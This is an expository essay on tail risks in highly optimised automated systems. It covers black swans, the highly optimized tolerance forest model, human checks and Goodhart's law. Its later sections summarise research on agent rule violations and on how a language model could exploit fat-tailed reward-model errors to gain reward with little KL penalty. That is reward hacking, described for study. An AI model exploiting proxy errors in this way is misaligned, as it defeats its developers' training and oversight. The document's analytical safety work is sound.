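# Black-swan risks from highly optimised autonomous systems, and deliberate human checks

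## Black swans and automated systems

Automated systems trade shares, steer cars, route internet traffic and, increasingly, do computer-based office work. Most of the time they do this faster and more cheaply than people could. But such a system can perform well for years and then, within seconds or days, cause more harm than all its earlier errors combined. On an ordinary day, for example, share-trading programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and few people notice them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) outlines what happened in the Flash Crash of 2010, when these programs overreacted to unusual market movements, their reactions amplified one another, and a trillion dollars of stock value disappeared within minutes.

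A trading program of this kind is an autonomous system, a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. It is also highly optimised, meaning its owners have tuned it closely to score well on a stated measure under the conditions they expect, leaving little slack. Operators try to limit the damage with human checks, which are planned points at which a person can stop, delay or change what the system does. How well these checks work depends a good deal on the kind of rare event they have to catch.

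### What counts as a black swan

The term "black swan" comes from Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability. People in the Old World believed that all swans were white until they reached Australia and saw black ones. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*, Taleb defines a black swan as an event with three features. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. And after it happens, people come up with explanations that make it look predictable.

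Whether an event is a surprise depends on the observer. Taleb notes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who carried them out. The Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Black swan*, a reference page on financial risk, retells his example of a turkey that humans feed for 1,000 days and then slaughter shortly before Christmas. The slaughter surprises the turkey, which has 1,000 days of evidence that people are kind, but it does not surprise the butcher.

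Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, distinguishes three kinds of black swan: events nobody has conceived of, events that other people know about but those bearing the risk do not, and events that everybody knows about but dismisses as too improbable to happen. The second kind seems to be common. Didier Sornette and Dmitry Chernov examined more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters. Sornette (2025) reports in *Mastering Uncertainty* that there were signs of danger, but fear of blame and bad incentives kept them from the people who needed them.

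A grey swan is an extreme event that people could foresee but mostly neglect. In *Grey swan tropical cyclones*, Lin and Emanuel define it more carefully as a storm that nobody would predict from history alone, but that people may foresee by combining historical data with physical knowledge. The Persian Gulf has no recorded tropical cyclone, so someone who looked only at the weather records would call one there a black swan. But Lin and Emanuel's model produces a Gulf cyclone that would raise a storm surge of about 4 metres at Dubai, with an estimated annual probability of about 1 in 10,000.

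People disagree about which events count as black swans. *The black swan paradox* (2025) recounts that many people called the Covid-19 pandemic one, but Taleb himself rejected the label. *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, from GARP, an association of risk managers, includes the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Fukushima disaster and recent ransomware attacks among the cases where organisations had warning but lacked protection. The distinction matters in designing automated systems because engineers can test against a grey swan once somebody has thought of it, but can prepare for a true black swan only by limiting how much damage any failure does.

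### Sornette's objection

Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argues that finance has far fewer black swans than people suppose. He thinks some extreme events form a separate population, which he calls "dragon-kings", and that they arise when identifiable mechanisms of self-amplification take over. He rejects the view that a great crash is just a small fall that did not stop. On that view, a large event would share every property of the small ones except its size, so nobody could tell in advance that it would be large.

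His worked example is a market that falls 10% on each of three successive days. The Nasdaq index falls 10% in a day about once in four years, or roughly one trading day in a thousand. If the days were independent, three such falls in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and would happen about once in four million years. Yet many crashes of that size or larger have occurred around the world within a few decades. The assumption of independence is wrong because each loss during a crash helps to cause the next.

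Sornette and his colleagues measured drawdowns, the total loss over a run of falls, instead of single-day losses. About 99% of the Nasdaq's drawdowns over 20 years fitted one distribution. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that the remaining few came from the same distribution, at the 99.9% confidence level. Across the markets they studied, two-thirds of such outliers were crashes that followed large bubbles. Sornette blames feedbacks such as imitation among investors and portfolio insurance, under which funds sell as prices fall and so push prices down further.

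The strength of the links between parts also seems to matter. Engineers call a system tightly coupled when one part's failure reaches others quickly, with little slack to stop it. Sornette describes experiments in which researchers gave rats a convulsant drug to strengthen the excitatory links between neurons. In nine rats on a low dose, seizure energies followed a single power law, a distribution in which large events thin out at a steady proportional rate. In 19 rats on the highest tolerable dose, an extra cluster of large seizures appeared on top of that distribution. Rats are very different from stock exchanges, but here researchers changed the coupling deliberately and the extremes changed too. The evidence from earthquakes is weaker. Sornette acknowledges that critics attribute the apparent cluster of large earthquakes to the way researchers divide up the map.

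Sornette heads his 2025 discussion of finance "the myth of black swans" and cites warnings that his group issued before the American housing peak of 2006 and before major falls in Chinese share prices. These successes are weak evidence without a count of false alarms, and a mechanism that researchers identify after a crash partly fits Taleb's third mark of a black swan, which is that people explain the event in hindsight. Sornette and Taleb are also partly answering different questions, since Sornette asks what caused the event and Taleb asks what the observer could have expected. A crash can have an identifiable cause and still be a black swan to a fund whose risk model treats each day as independent.

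The disagreement affects how to prepare for large failures. If they have precursors, a monitoring system can watch for those signs and somebody can act early. Taleb would rather make systems robust to errors than improve the predictions. The Flash Crash, with its feedback loop, looks more like a dragon-king than an event that came without warning, though that does not mean anyone could have predicted the date.

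### Thin and fat tails

Both sides agree that extreme events dominate some domains and hardly matter in others. The difference lies in the tail of the distribution, the part that covers rare, large values. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb illustrates this by comparing height with wealth. If two randomly chosen people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each, since a split of 4 metres and 10 centimetres is impossible. If two randomly chosen people instead have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000.

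Height has a thin tail. It is well described by the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which a value more than three standard deviations above the average has a probability of 0.00135. Two independent values that high have a probability of about 1.8 in a million, while a single value more than six standard deviations above the average has a probability of about one in a billion. If losses follow this distribution, two moderately bad events are therefore nearly two thousand times likelier than one event of twice the size, and a very bad total comes from many bad events. Wealth has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the total or the average. If losses have a fat tail, ruin usually comes from a single event.

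A fat-tailed system often looks calmer from day to day than one that follows a normal distribution. Under the normal distribution, 68% of observations fall within one standard deviation of the average. Taleb points out that this share rises to between 75% and 95% as the tails fatten, for example to mimic financial markets. There are more quiet days, fewer middling ones and an occasional disaster. A manager who judges a fat-tailed automated system by its typical week is looking at the least informative part of its behaviour. The average loss over past years may also be far below the true average, because the event that dominates the true average has not happened yet.

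Some automated systems do not have fat-tailed losses. When a machine sorts parcels one at a time, for example, each error affects only one parcel. Extreme losses are a greater concern when copies of one program act together, or when a system's outputs change the conditions it then responds to.

### What a clean record proves

Many runs without a failure do not show that a system's failure rate is about zero. After n cases without an adverse event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided that n is larger than 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives this formula as a corrective for surgeons who claimed zero mortality in their series of operations.

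If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p is the value at which a perfect record has a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0003, or about one failure in 3,300 runs. That rate may be acceptable for a surgeon, but a program that runs a million times a day could have the same clean record and still fail 300 times a day. Its owners would need three million clean runs to lower the limit to one failure a day.

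The American aviation regulator works with a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate from the flight record alone, at 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic error, or some 34 years of continuous flying by a fleet of 10,000 aircraft. Nobody can wait that long before letting an aircraft fly, so the argument for its safety has to rest on other evidence, such as knowledge of how the parts fail.

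Even 3/n is an optimistic figure. The textbook *Statistics for Business* states that the interval requires independent events with a constant probability. Runs of one program are often not independent, because every copy shares the same fault and a single odd input can trigger it in all of them at once. The probability also changes when the owners update the software, users change what they ask for, or other firms' programs begin to react to it. On day 1,000, the turkey could have done the arithmetic correctly and concluded that its daily risk of slaughter was below 0.3%, because the rule does not account for the approach of Christmas.

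The formula also counts failures without weighting them by severity. Three hundred misprinted invoices are a nuisance, but when losses are fat-tailed, one failure within the permitted range could cost more than the system has ever saved.

### Rare failures in AI systems

AI safety researchers adopted the term "black swan" some years ago. In their 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues treated resistance to black swans and tail risks as one part of robustness, alongside resistance to deliberate attack. They gave the example of a self-driving car, which has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden but disregard one on a shirt, on an open gate or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. They observed that enormous collections of driving data had not made the cars of that time robust to such cases, and they called for benchmarks that use extreme or simulated conditions to test systems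 until they fail. By Taleb's standard, most of these cases are grey swans at best, because they are easy to imagine. The researchers' usage is looser than his, and "long tail" would often be more accurate.

Rare failures also make it hard to prove that every copy of a system always behaves safely, and testing alone cannot prove it. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each run, which is far lower than most tests could establish. At a million independent runs a day, the chance of no failures is about 37% over one day and less than one in a thousand over a week. A developer can instead try to show that failures are rare, or that a single failure cannot do much harm.

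More recently, researchers have tried to measure how dependable AI agents are. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed their framework from aviation, nuclear power and other fields that certify dangerous equipment. They defined twelve measures under four headings: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on how bad the consequences get.

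Their consistency measure shows why an agent's average success rate is a poor guide to how predictably it behaves. For each task, they compute (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because both are predictable. An agent that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and handling files. They also used τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service, but only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier checking had found free of errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail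 at random 20% of the time.

Over 24 months of releases, AI agents became substantially more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall, with moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. They coped well with broken tools but often failed when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Their stated confidence came closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which is what a human reviewer most needs to know.

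The safety results are more encouraging. The most recent models broke the rules of the customer-service task much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common fault. Rabanser and colleagues still kept safety out of their overall score, reasoning that violations are "a tail phenomenon" that an average would hide.

Their safety formula multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracts the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one 1.0, so an agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a severe violation on 1% of tasks. Because severity is capped at 1.0, a catastrophe can count no more than any other severe violation.

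The tests are also small, with five runs of 26 tasks, or 130 runs. If an agent completed all of them without a severe violation, the 3/n rule would still put the upper limit on its rate at about 2.3%, and the true uncertainty is wider because repeated runs of one task are not independent. The study used another language model to judge violations and tried only one software set-up per benchmark. It is good evidence that agents remain erratic in ordinary use, but it provides very little evidence about failures that occur once in a million runs.

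### Three kinds of human check

How much this unreliability matters depends on whether a person checks the agent's output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants have been able to spread despite their faults because programmers can catch errors when they review suggestions before accepting them. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a person.

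The programmer's review is an approval gate, a check in which an action waits until a person permits it. The drawback is that a slow reviewer delays the action. The gate's value depends on whether the reviewer can recognise a bad action.

Under supervision, the system acts while a person watches and may intervene, like a driver with a hand near the wheel of a self-driving car. Harm can occur while the person is still responding, so supervision can work only if the person can notice the failure, decide what to do and make the remedy take effect before the damage is done.

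An automatic pause is a halt or delay that a preset rule triggers, as when an exchange stops trading after prices fall by a fixed amount. The pause begins without anyone having to notice a problem, and it may give people time to decide what to do next. But somebody has to choose the trigger beforehand, which requires some idea of what trouble will look like.

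## Optimising against expected hazards

Designers who tune a system for a risky environment usually work from a list of expected hazards, with a rough probability for each, and put most of the available protection into guarding against the likely ones. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle argue that this sensible policy tends to produce systems that cope very well with ordinary trouble but occasionally suffer an enormous loss.

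The term "highly optimized tolerance" covers systems that engineers or natural selection have optimised for high output despite an external hazard. They are efficient and withstand the hazards their designers planned for, but they are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances. Their structure is specialised, unlike a random arrangement, which would look much the same everywhere. Their losses follow a power law, so the distribution of losses has a fat tail.

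### The forest model

Carlson and Doyle illustrate the idea with an imaginary forest on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. Each cell either holds a tree or is empty, and a single spark lands somewhere on the grid. Nothing burns if the spark lands on an empty cell, but if it lands on a tree, the fire spreads to neighbouring trees until it has burnt every tree connected to the first. The yield is the average share of cells that still hold a tree afterwards.

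A forester gets the highest yield by planting densely and leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks, although each firebreak takes up land that could have held trees. If every cell were planted, any spark would burn the whole forest. A very sparse forest is safe but produces little timber.

In the model, sparks are most likely in the upper left corner, and their probability falls from there like the tail of a bell curve. By Carlson and Doyle's formula, a spark in the opposite corner is more than a billion billion times less likely. The forester knows these probabilities exactly.

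Carlson and Doyle looked for good layouts in two ways. In one, they allowed only straight horizontal and vertical firebreaks and searched for the best number and positions. In the other, they started with an empty grid and added one tree at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. This second method examines only a tiny fraction of possible layouts, yet it reached yields above 0.9. Both methods put firebreaks where sparks were common, which left small patches of trees there and large unbroken patches elsewhere.

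A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an isolated block has 110 trees, in 11 rows of ten. Clearing the middle row removes ten trees and leaves two blocks of 50. If the spark has a probability q of landing in the original block and is equally likely to land anywhere in it, the firebreak lowers the expected loss to fire from 110q trees to about 45q. That saves about 65q trees on average, which is more than the ten removed only if q is above roughly 15%. Where sparks are rarer than that, the forester does better to leave the block whole and accept that a spark would burn all of it.

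### How thin-tailed sparks cause fat-tailed fires

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out how large the patches should be. Suppose that sparks have density p at some point in the forest and that the patch around that point has area s. The expected fire damage there is p × s. Smaller patches reduce this damage but need more firebreak. The length of a patch's edge grows with √s, so the amount of firebreak per unit of area is proportional to √s ÷ s, or 1/√s. If k stands for the cost of firebreaks, the forester wants to minimise

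p × s + k/√s.

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives p = k/(2s^(3/2)), so the best patch size is proportional to p^(−2/3). Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best patch is 100 times larger.

The distribution of fire sizes follows from this rule. If sparks follow a two-dimensional bell curve, a spark has a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing where the density of sparks is less than a thousandth of its peak. The patches there are at least 100 times larger than the patch at the peak. A spark has a one-in-a-million chance of landing where patches are at least 10,000 times larger. In general, the probability of a fire of size s or more is proportional to s^(−3/2), which is a power law. This relationship holds only up to a point, since no fire can be larger than the forest.

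A fire 100 times larger is therefore only 1,000 times rarer, whereas probabilities under a bell curve fall much faster. Fire sizes in this model have a fat tail, even though the sparks have a thin one, because the forester leaves large patches where sparks are unlikely.

### When the map is wrong

The layout works well only while sparks follow the expected pattern. If sparks become equally likely everywhere, a patch's chance of burning is proportional to its area. Suppose the forester left half the forest as a single patch because sparks almost never landed there. That patch now has a one-in-two chance of burning. Carlson and Doyle find that larger fires then become more frequent than smaller ones, reversing the original distribution.

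A small flaw in the layout can also lead to large losses. If a tree grows in one cell of a firebreak, fire can cross there and burn the patches on both sides. In a randomly planted forest, small changes like this do not alter the distribution of fires.

Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011), in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, tested how changing the spark pattern affected a larger grid of 128 by 128 cells. They optimised the forest for sparks centred on the top left corner, then moved the centre to a random place and averaged the results over 30 to 80 repetitions. They also divided the grid among different numbers of owners, each looking after only their own plot. The forest with a single planner was fragile, while those with between 16 and 1,024 owners were markedly less so.

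This is because owners cannot rely on their neighbours to stop a fire, so they put firebreaks around their own plots, including in places where a single planner would have none. The forest therefore has some protection wherever the sparks move. With fewer than about 256 owners, this duplication did little harm in most settings, and the overall result stayed fairly close to the single planner's.

Dividing the forest among more owners, however, made the larger fires bigger under the expected spark pattern. With thousands of owners and no planting cost, the yield fell almost to zero, because owners of tiny plots had little reason to leave any land empty. The experiment is therefore better evidence for spreading protection around than for having many independent decision-makers.

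### Dividing a fixed amount of protection

The same reasoning works without a forest. Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, consider a designer who has a fixed total of protection to divide among several hazards. Each hazard has a probability p and receives an amount of protection r. In a slightly simplified version of their formula, the loss if the hazard occurs is

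l = r^(−β),

where β is a positive number that describes how quickly the loss grows as protection is withdrawn. The designer wants to minimise the expected loss, which is the sum of p × l over all the hazards.

At the best division, the designer cannot gain by moving a little protection from one hazard to another. The last unit of protection must therefore reduce the expected loss by the same amount everywhere. Differentiating p × r^(−β) gives the size of that reduction:

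β × p × r^(−β−1) = a constant.

So p is proportional to r^(1+β). Since r = l^(−1/β), p is proportional to l^(−(1+1/β)). Under the best design, rarer hazards therefore cause larger losses when they occur.

Suppose that β is 1, the total protection is 1, and there are two hazards with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. An equal split gives each hazard 0.5 units of protection, and the loss is 2 whichever one occurs. To minimise the expected loss, the designer should instead divide protection in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which are about 0.995 and 0.1. The common hazard then gets about 0.909 units and the rare one about 0.091. Their losses are about 1.10 and 10.95, so the expected loss is

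0.99 × 1.10 + 0.01 × 10.95 ≈ 1.20.

Optimising has cut the expected loss by 40% but made the rare loss more than five times as large. In a run of 50 events, there is about a 60% chance that the rare hazard never occurs. A manager who then sees only the common hazard will overestimate the benefit, concluding that the new design has cut losses by 45%.

If the two hazards are in fact equally likely, the optimised design's expected loss rises to about 6.0, while the equal split's remains 2. The optimised design does better as long as the rare hazard's true probability is below about 9%. The designer can therefore underestimate that probability several-fold and still have a lower loss on average.

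Underestimating the rare hazard can do more harm. If the designer puts its probability at 0.0001 when it is really 0.01, the division that looks best gives it so little protection that the loss is about 101 if it occurs. The true expected loss is about 2.01, so all the benefit of optimising is lost. Doyle and Carlson warn that wrong probabilities can have disastrous effects, especially for rare hazards, which get the least protection. The probabilities of rare hazards are also the hardest to estimate. By the 3/n rule, a designer who has watched 300 independent events without seeing a particular hazard cannot exclude a probability of 1% for it.

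### Accepting a slightly worse average

Newman and colleagues object to maximising the average yield even when the forester's map is perfect, because the forest with the highest average yield still has disastrous fires far more often than a bell curve would suggest. They compare this with the well-known result that a gambler who maximises total return is certain to go broke eventually.

Their alternative is "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD. The forester gives large losses extra weight by maximising the average of

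u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α,

where s is the share of the forest that burns. If α is 1, this is the same as maximising yield. Lower values of α represent more aversion to risk, and below zero the forester treats the loss of the whole forest as infinitely bad. The resulting layouts still have a power law for small fires, but large fires become much rarer and the total loss of the forest no longer occurs.

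On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, this protection reduced the average yield by less than 2%, even for the most cautious of these foresters. The average yield was 0.904 for the ordinary optimum, 0.900 for α = −3 and 0.888 for α = −5.

The example with two hazards behaves similarly. A simple way to give large losses extra weight is to minimise the sum of p × l² instead of p × l. The best split of protection is then proportional to the cube roots of the probabilities, which cuts the rare loss to about 5.6 and raises the expected loss by about 5%.

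| Division of protection | Common loss | Rare loss | Expected loss at 0.99 and 0.01 | Expected loss if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimise average loss | 1.10 | 10.95 | 1.20 | 6.03 |
| Minimise average squared loss | 1.22 | 5.63 | 1.26 | 3.42 |

Moving some protection from common hazards to a rare one barely changes the average loss, because the average is nearly flat around its optimum. The common loss rises slightly and the rare loss falls steeply, but the two changes almost cancel out in the average. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) gives comparable examples in biology, from the control of genes to large neural networks, in which widely different settings perform almost equally well. If an engineered system has the same property, its designers can choose, from many nearly optimal versions, one with a smaller worst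 case. The paper adds that the property depends on both the mechanism and the task, so designers would have to check for it.

Newman and colleagues also conjecture, without testing it, that COLD designs should hold up better against flawed firebreaks and changed spark patterns. They reason that the largest patches are smaller, so if a gap joins two patches, the resulting fire is smaller. They also note that the losses from caution could be larger in other models.

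Engineers often take the simpler precaution of designing for less than peak performance. In the forest, this means planting fewer trees than the number that gives the highest yield. Carlson and Doyle say that a design can withstand flaws or multiple sparks if it gives up some yield in this way. But they also found power-law tails across a range of densities below the peak. A forester who plants fewer trees without breaking up the large patches may therefore lose yield and still be exposed to the largest fires.

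### Objections to the model

Carlson and Doyle say their forest model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". It has one spark, no firefighters and a forester who knows every probability. The model shows that optimisation can cause rare, large losses, but it is not evidence of how often this happens in trading systems or aircraft.

At the same density, the expected fires in an optimised forest are much smaller than in a random one, so the model also gives little support to the idea that optimisation is dangerous in itself. In Carlson and Doyle's comparison, the random forest had the largest average fires even though it had the fewest trees. Replacing careful planting with random planting to avoid a disaster would result in less timber and more fire. An optimised layout is better compared with one that protects the forest more evenly and has almost the same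 yield.

Power laws can also arise without any design. In a rival theory, self-organised criticality, a system drifts by itself towards a critical point at which events of all sizes occur. In the forest version, trees sprout at random and lightning burns them, until the forest settles near a density at which connected clusters range from tiny to enormous. This forest looks similar everywhere and has a low yield. Changing where lightning strikes has little effect on it but a large effect on an optimised forest.

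A power law in a system's losses is therefore not enough to show that somebody optimised the system. Carlson and Doyle call the power law the least consequential of the features they list. They suggest testing for optimisation by making small rearrangements to the system or changing the conditions at its edges. If its behaviour changes radically, the system is probably highly optimised.

The two theories also have different implications for prevention. A large fire can begin almost anywhere in a critical forest, but in an optimised forest anyone with the layout can identify the large patches in advance, even if nobody knows when a spark will reach one. Engineers who suspect their system is the optimised kind can start by looking for where it has the least protection.

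In *Re-inventing Willis*, Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that Carlson and Doyle's general model produces a power law only because it assumes power laws. The model takes the cost of a failure to be a power of its size, and likewise the cost of the protection needed to contain it. In the simplest case, the distribution of failure probabilities across sites is also a power law. But Simkin and Roychowdhury show that a wide range of other distributions would give the same result, provided that the number of sites does not vanish as the probability of failure approaches zero.

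In the forest, the two remaining assumptions come from geometry, because a patch's area grows with the square of its width while its edge grows in proportion to its width. No such rule connects what a firm spends on testing a trading program to the size of the program's worst loss.

Doyle and Carlson also include a case, data compression, in which losses do not follow a power law. Common symbols get shorter codes than rare ones. The loss is the code's length, which is ideally log₂(1/p) bits for a symbol with probability p. A symbol that makes up half the text needs one bit, while a symbol that appears once in a million places needs about 20. This design also neglects rare events, but the loss grows slowly as events become rarer. Whether optimisation leads to a fat tail thus depends on how fast losses grow as protection is reduced.

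Real data do not settle the matter either. Doyle and Carlson found a close match between their formula and the sizes of 4,284 fires on land managed by the US Fish and Wildlife Service between 1986 and 1995. But they acknowledge that nobody optimised those forests as a whole. They also say that the distribution of recent fires does not seem to differ much from the historical record before people intervened, which makes it harder to attribute the pattern to human design.

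The predictions also vary with the version of the model. For a two-dimensional forest, Newman and colleagues predict that the probability of a fire of size s or more falls as s^(−3/2), but the distribution for real forest fires is closer to s^(−1/2). Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, attribute the discrepancy to the density of firebreaks, with the steeper curve applying where they are dense and the shallower one where they are sparse. That may well be right, but matching the data is weaker support for a theory that can produce either curve.

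### Hazards missing from the list

Even if these objections are correct, a designer who minimises expected loss will give less protection to hazards that seem less likely, provided that extra protection has diminishing returns. Those hazards will then do more damage when they occur. This does not depend on a power law. The optimised system may still be much better than an unplanned one, but its largest losses will tend to come from hazards that the designer underestimated or left out.

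A hazard missing from the list has, in effect, a probability of zero, so it gets no protection of its own. The allocation formula then puts no limit on the loss it can cause. In a real system, the loss is limited only by the size of the system, unless protection against another hazard happens to help. More optimisation cannot fix this, because it only improves how protection is divided among the hazards already on the list.

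Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, call a property of a system robust only with respect to a stated set of disturbances. An engineer who calls a system robust without naming the disturbances therefore leaves out the most important part of the claim. Alderson and Doyle also regard automated controls as the main source of "robust yet fragile" systems, because controls that keep a system stable in normal conditions can cause extreme failures if they break down or an attacker takes them over.

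They cite the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket as an example. Its backup flight computer ran the same program as the primary, so it protected against a hardware fault in one machine but not against a mistake in the program. Shortly after launch, a software fault crashed the primary computer. The system switched to the backup, but the same fault had crashed that computer moments earlier, and the rocket was lost. The fault was in code left over from Ariane 4 that the new rocket did not need at that stage of its flight.

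A forester who distrusts the map can limit the size of every patch, even where sparks seem unlikely. This reduces yield somewhat in those areas, but it limits the damage from any single fire without the forester having to predict where it will start. The limit still depends on working firebreaks, so someone also has to check them for gaps.

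## Optimising an imperfect goal

Owners of automated systems often cannot measure exactly what they want, so they give the system a proxy, a measurable goal that stands in for the real one. A video service may use minutes watched, for example, because it cannot measure whether people are glad they watched. A proxy can track the real aim well until a system is optimised for it, and then stop doing so. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

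### Choosing the best of 1,000

Suppose an owner picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 options, where each score is the option's true value plus an error. If true values and errors are independent and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the winning score averages about 4.6. Half of that is true value and half is error, because the two vary equally, so the expected true value of the choice is about 2.3. The best option in the pool is worth about 3.2 on average. The errors therefore reduce the value of the choice, but it is still much better than a random one.

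Fat-tailed errors give a very different result. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x², for any x of at least 1. The largest of 1,000 errors is typically around 30, while hardly any true value is above 3. The option with the largest error therefore nearly always scores highest, whatever its true value, and the expected true value of the chosen option is only about 0.08.

| Number of options | True value of the best option | True value of the choice, thin-tailed errors | True value of the choice, fat-tailed errors |
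|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

With thin-tailed errors, a longer search finds better options. With fat-tailed errors, it mostly finds bigger errors.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider the options that score above a threshold and then raise the threshold. If the errors have a fat tail and true values have a much thinner one, the average true value of these options falls back to the average for the whole pool. If the errors have a sufficiently thin tail and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

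Both results assume that errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example of what can happen when they are not. The score is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones, whose true value is between −1 and 1. The errors all have thin tails and average zero, but almost every extremely high score belongs to a middling option with a large positive error, so strict selection cannot get the owner a true value much above 1.

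### A penalty for straying

Developers of language models face this problem when they train on human ratings. People compare answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the language model to earn more predicted reward. The reward model is a proxy and makes errors. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the language model before this stage of training. They maximise

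average reward − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P/Q) over the new model's answers, where P is the new model's probability of giving an answer and Q is the base model's.

Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the errors have a fat tail. With the same 1/x² tail as before, the base model gives an answer with an error above 1,000 about once in a million times. If a new model gives such answers once in 100 times, its average reward rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is about 0.08. The base model gives answers with errors above a million only about once in a trillion times. A model that gives those answers once in 100,000 times also gains at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.00015. It is no more useful than the base model, because it behaves the same way in the other 99,999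 cases. By going further into the tail, a model can gain any amount of reward with an arbitrarily small penalty.

The proof shows that such models exist but does not show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the details of training. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for a new model that is merely no better than the old one.

They then tested two open reward models by scoring 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 pieces of text from a chat model. The rewards mostly looked thin-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards. A model that used their best find in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward, which is very little for that much divergence. These results are reassuring about those two models, but both were small even for 2024, and nobody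 can search more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

Thin tails do not guarantee a good outcome either. An earlier experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues found that true performance fell when training optimised too hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value were not independent in that experiment, because features that fool the reward model may also make an answer worse.

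Developers can remove a fat tail by capping the reward, but a cap can also leave the system with no reason to treat a disastrous outcome as worse than a bad one. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading program rewarded for profit. If its owners cap gains and losses, the program has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a merely large one.

### Why the result can be harmful

Optimisation can produce a useless choice, but it can also make things worse than they were at the start. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers an explanation of the second outcome based on scarce resources.

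In one model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits what is possible, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot maximises it. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

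One of their examples is a content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total utility of 16. As the system trades diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement, total utility rises with the proxy until all four are at 5 and the total is 20. But the proxy is then only 10 and can still rise to about 14.1, so the system continues until diversity and well-being are both zero. Total utility is then also about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

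The loss in this example is modest because pushing diversity below zero would free no further resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under two conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. The first is that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad, and diminishing returns are one common reason for this. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

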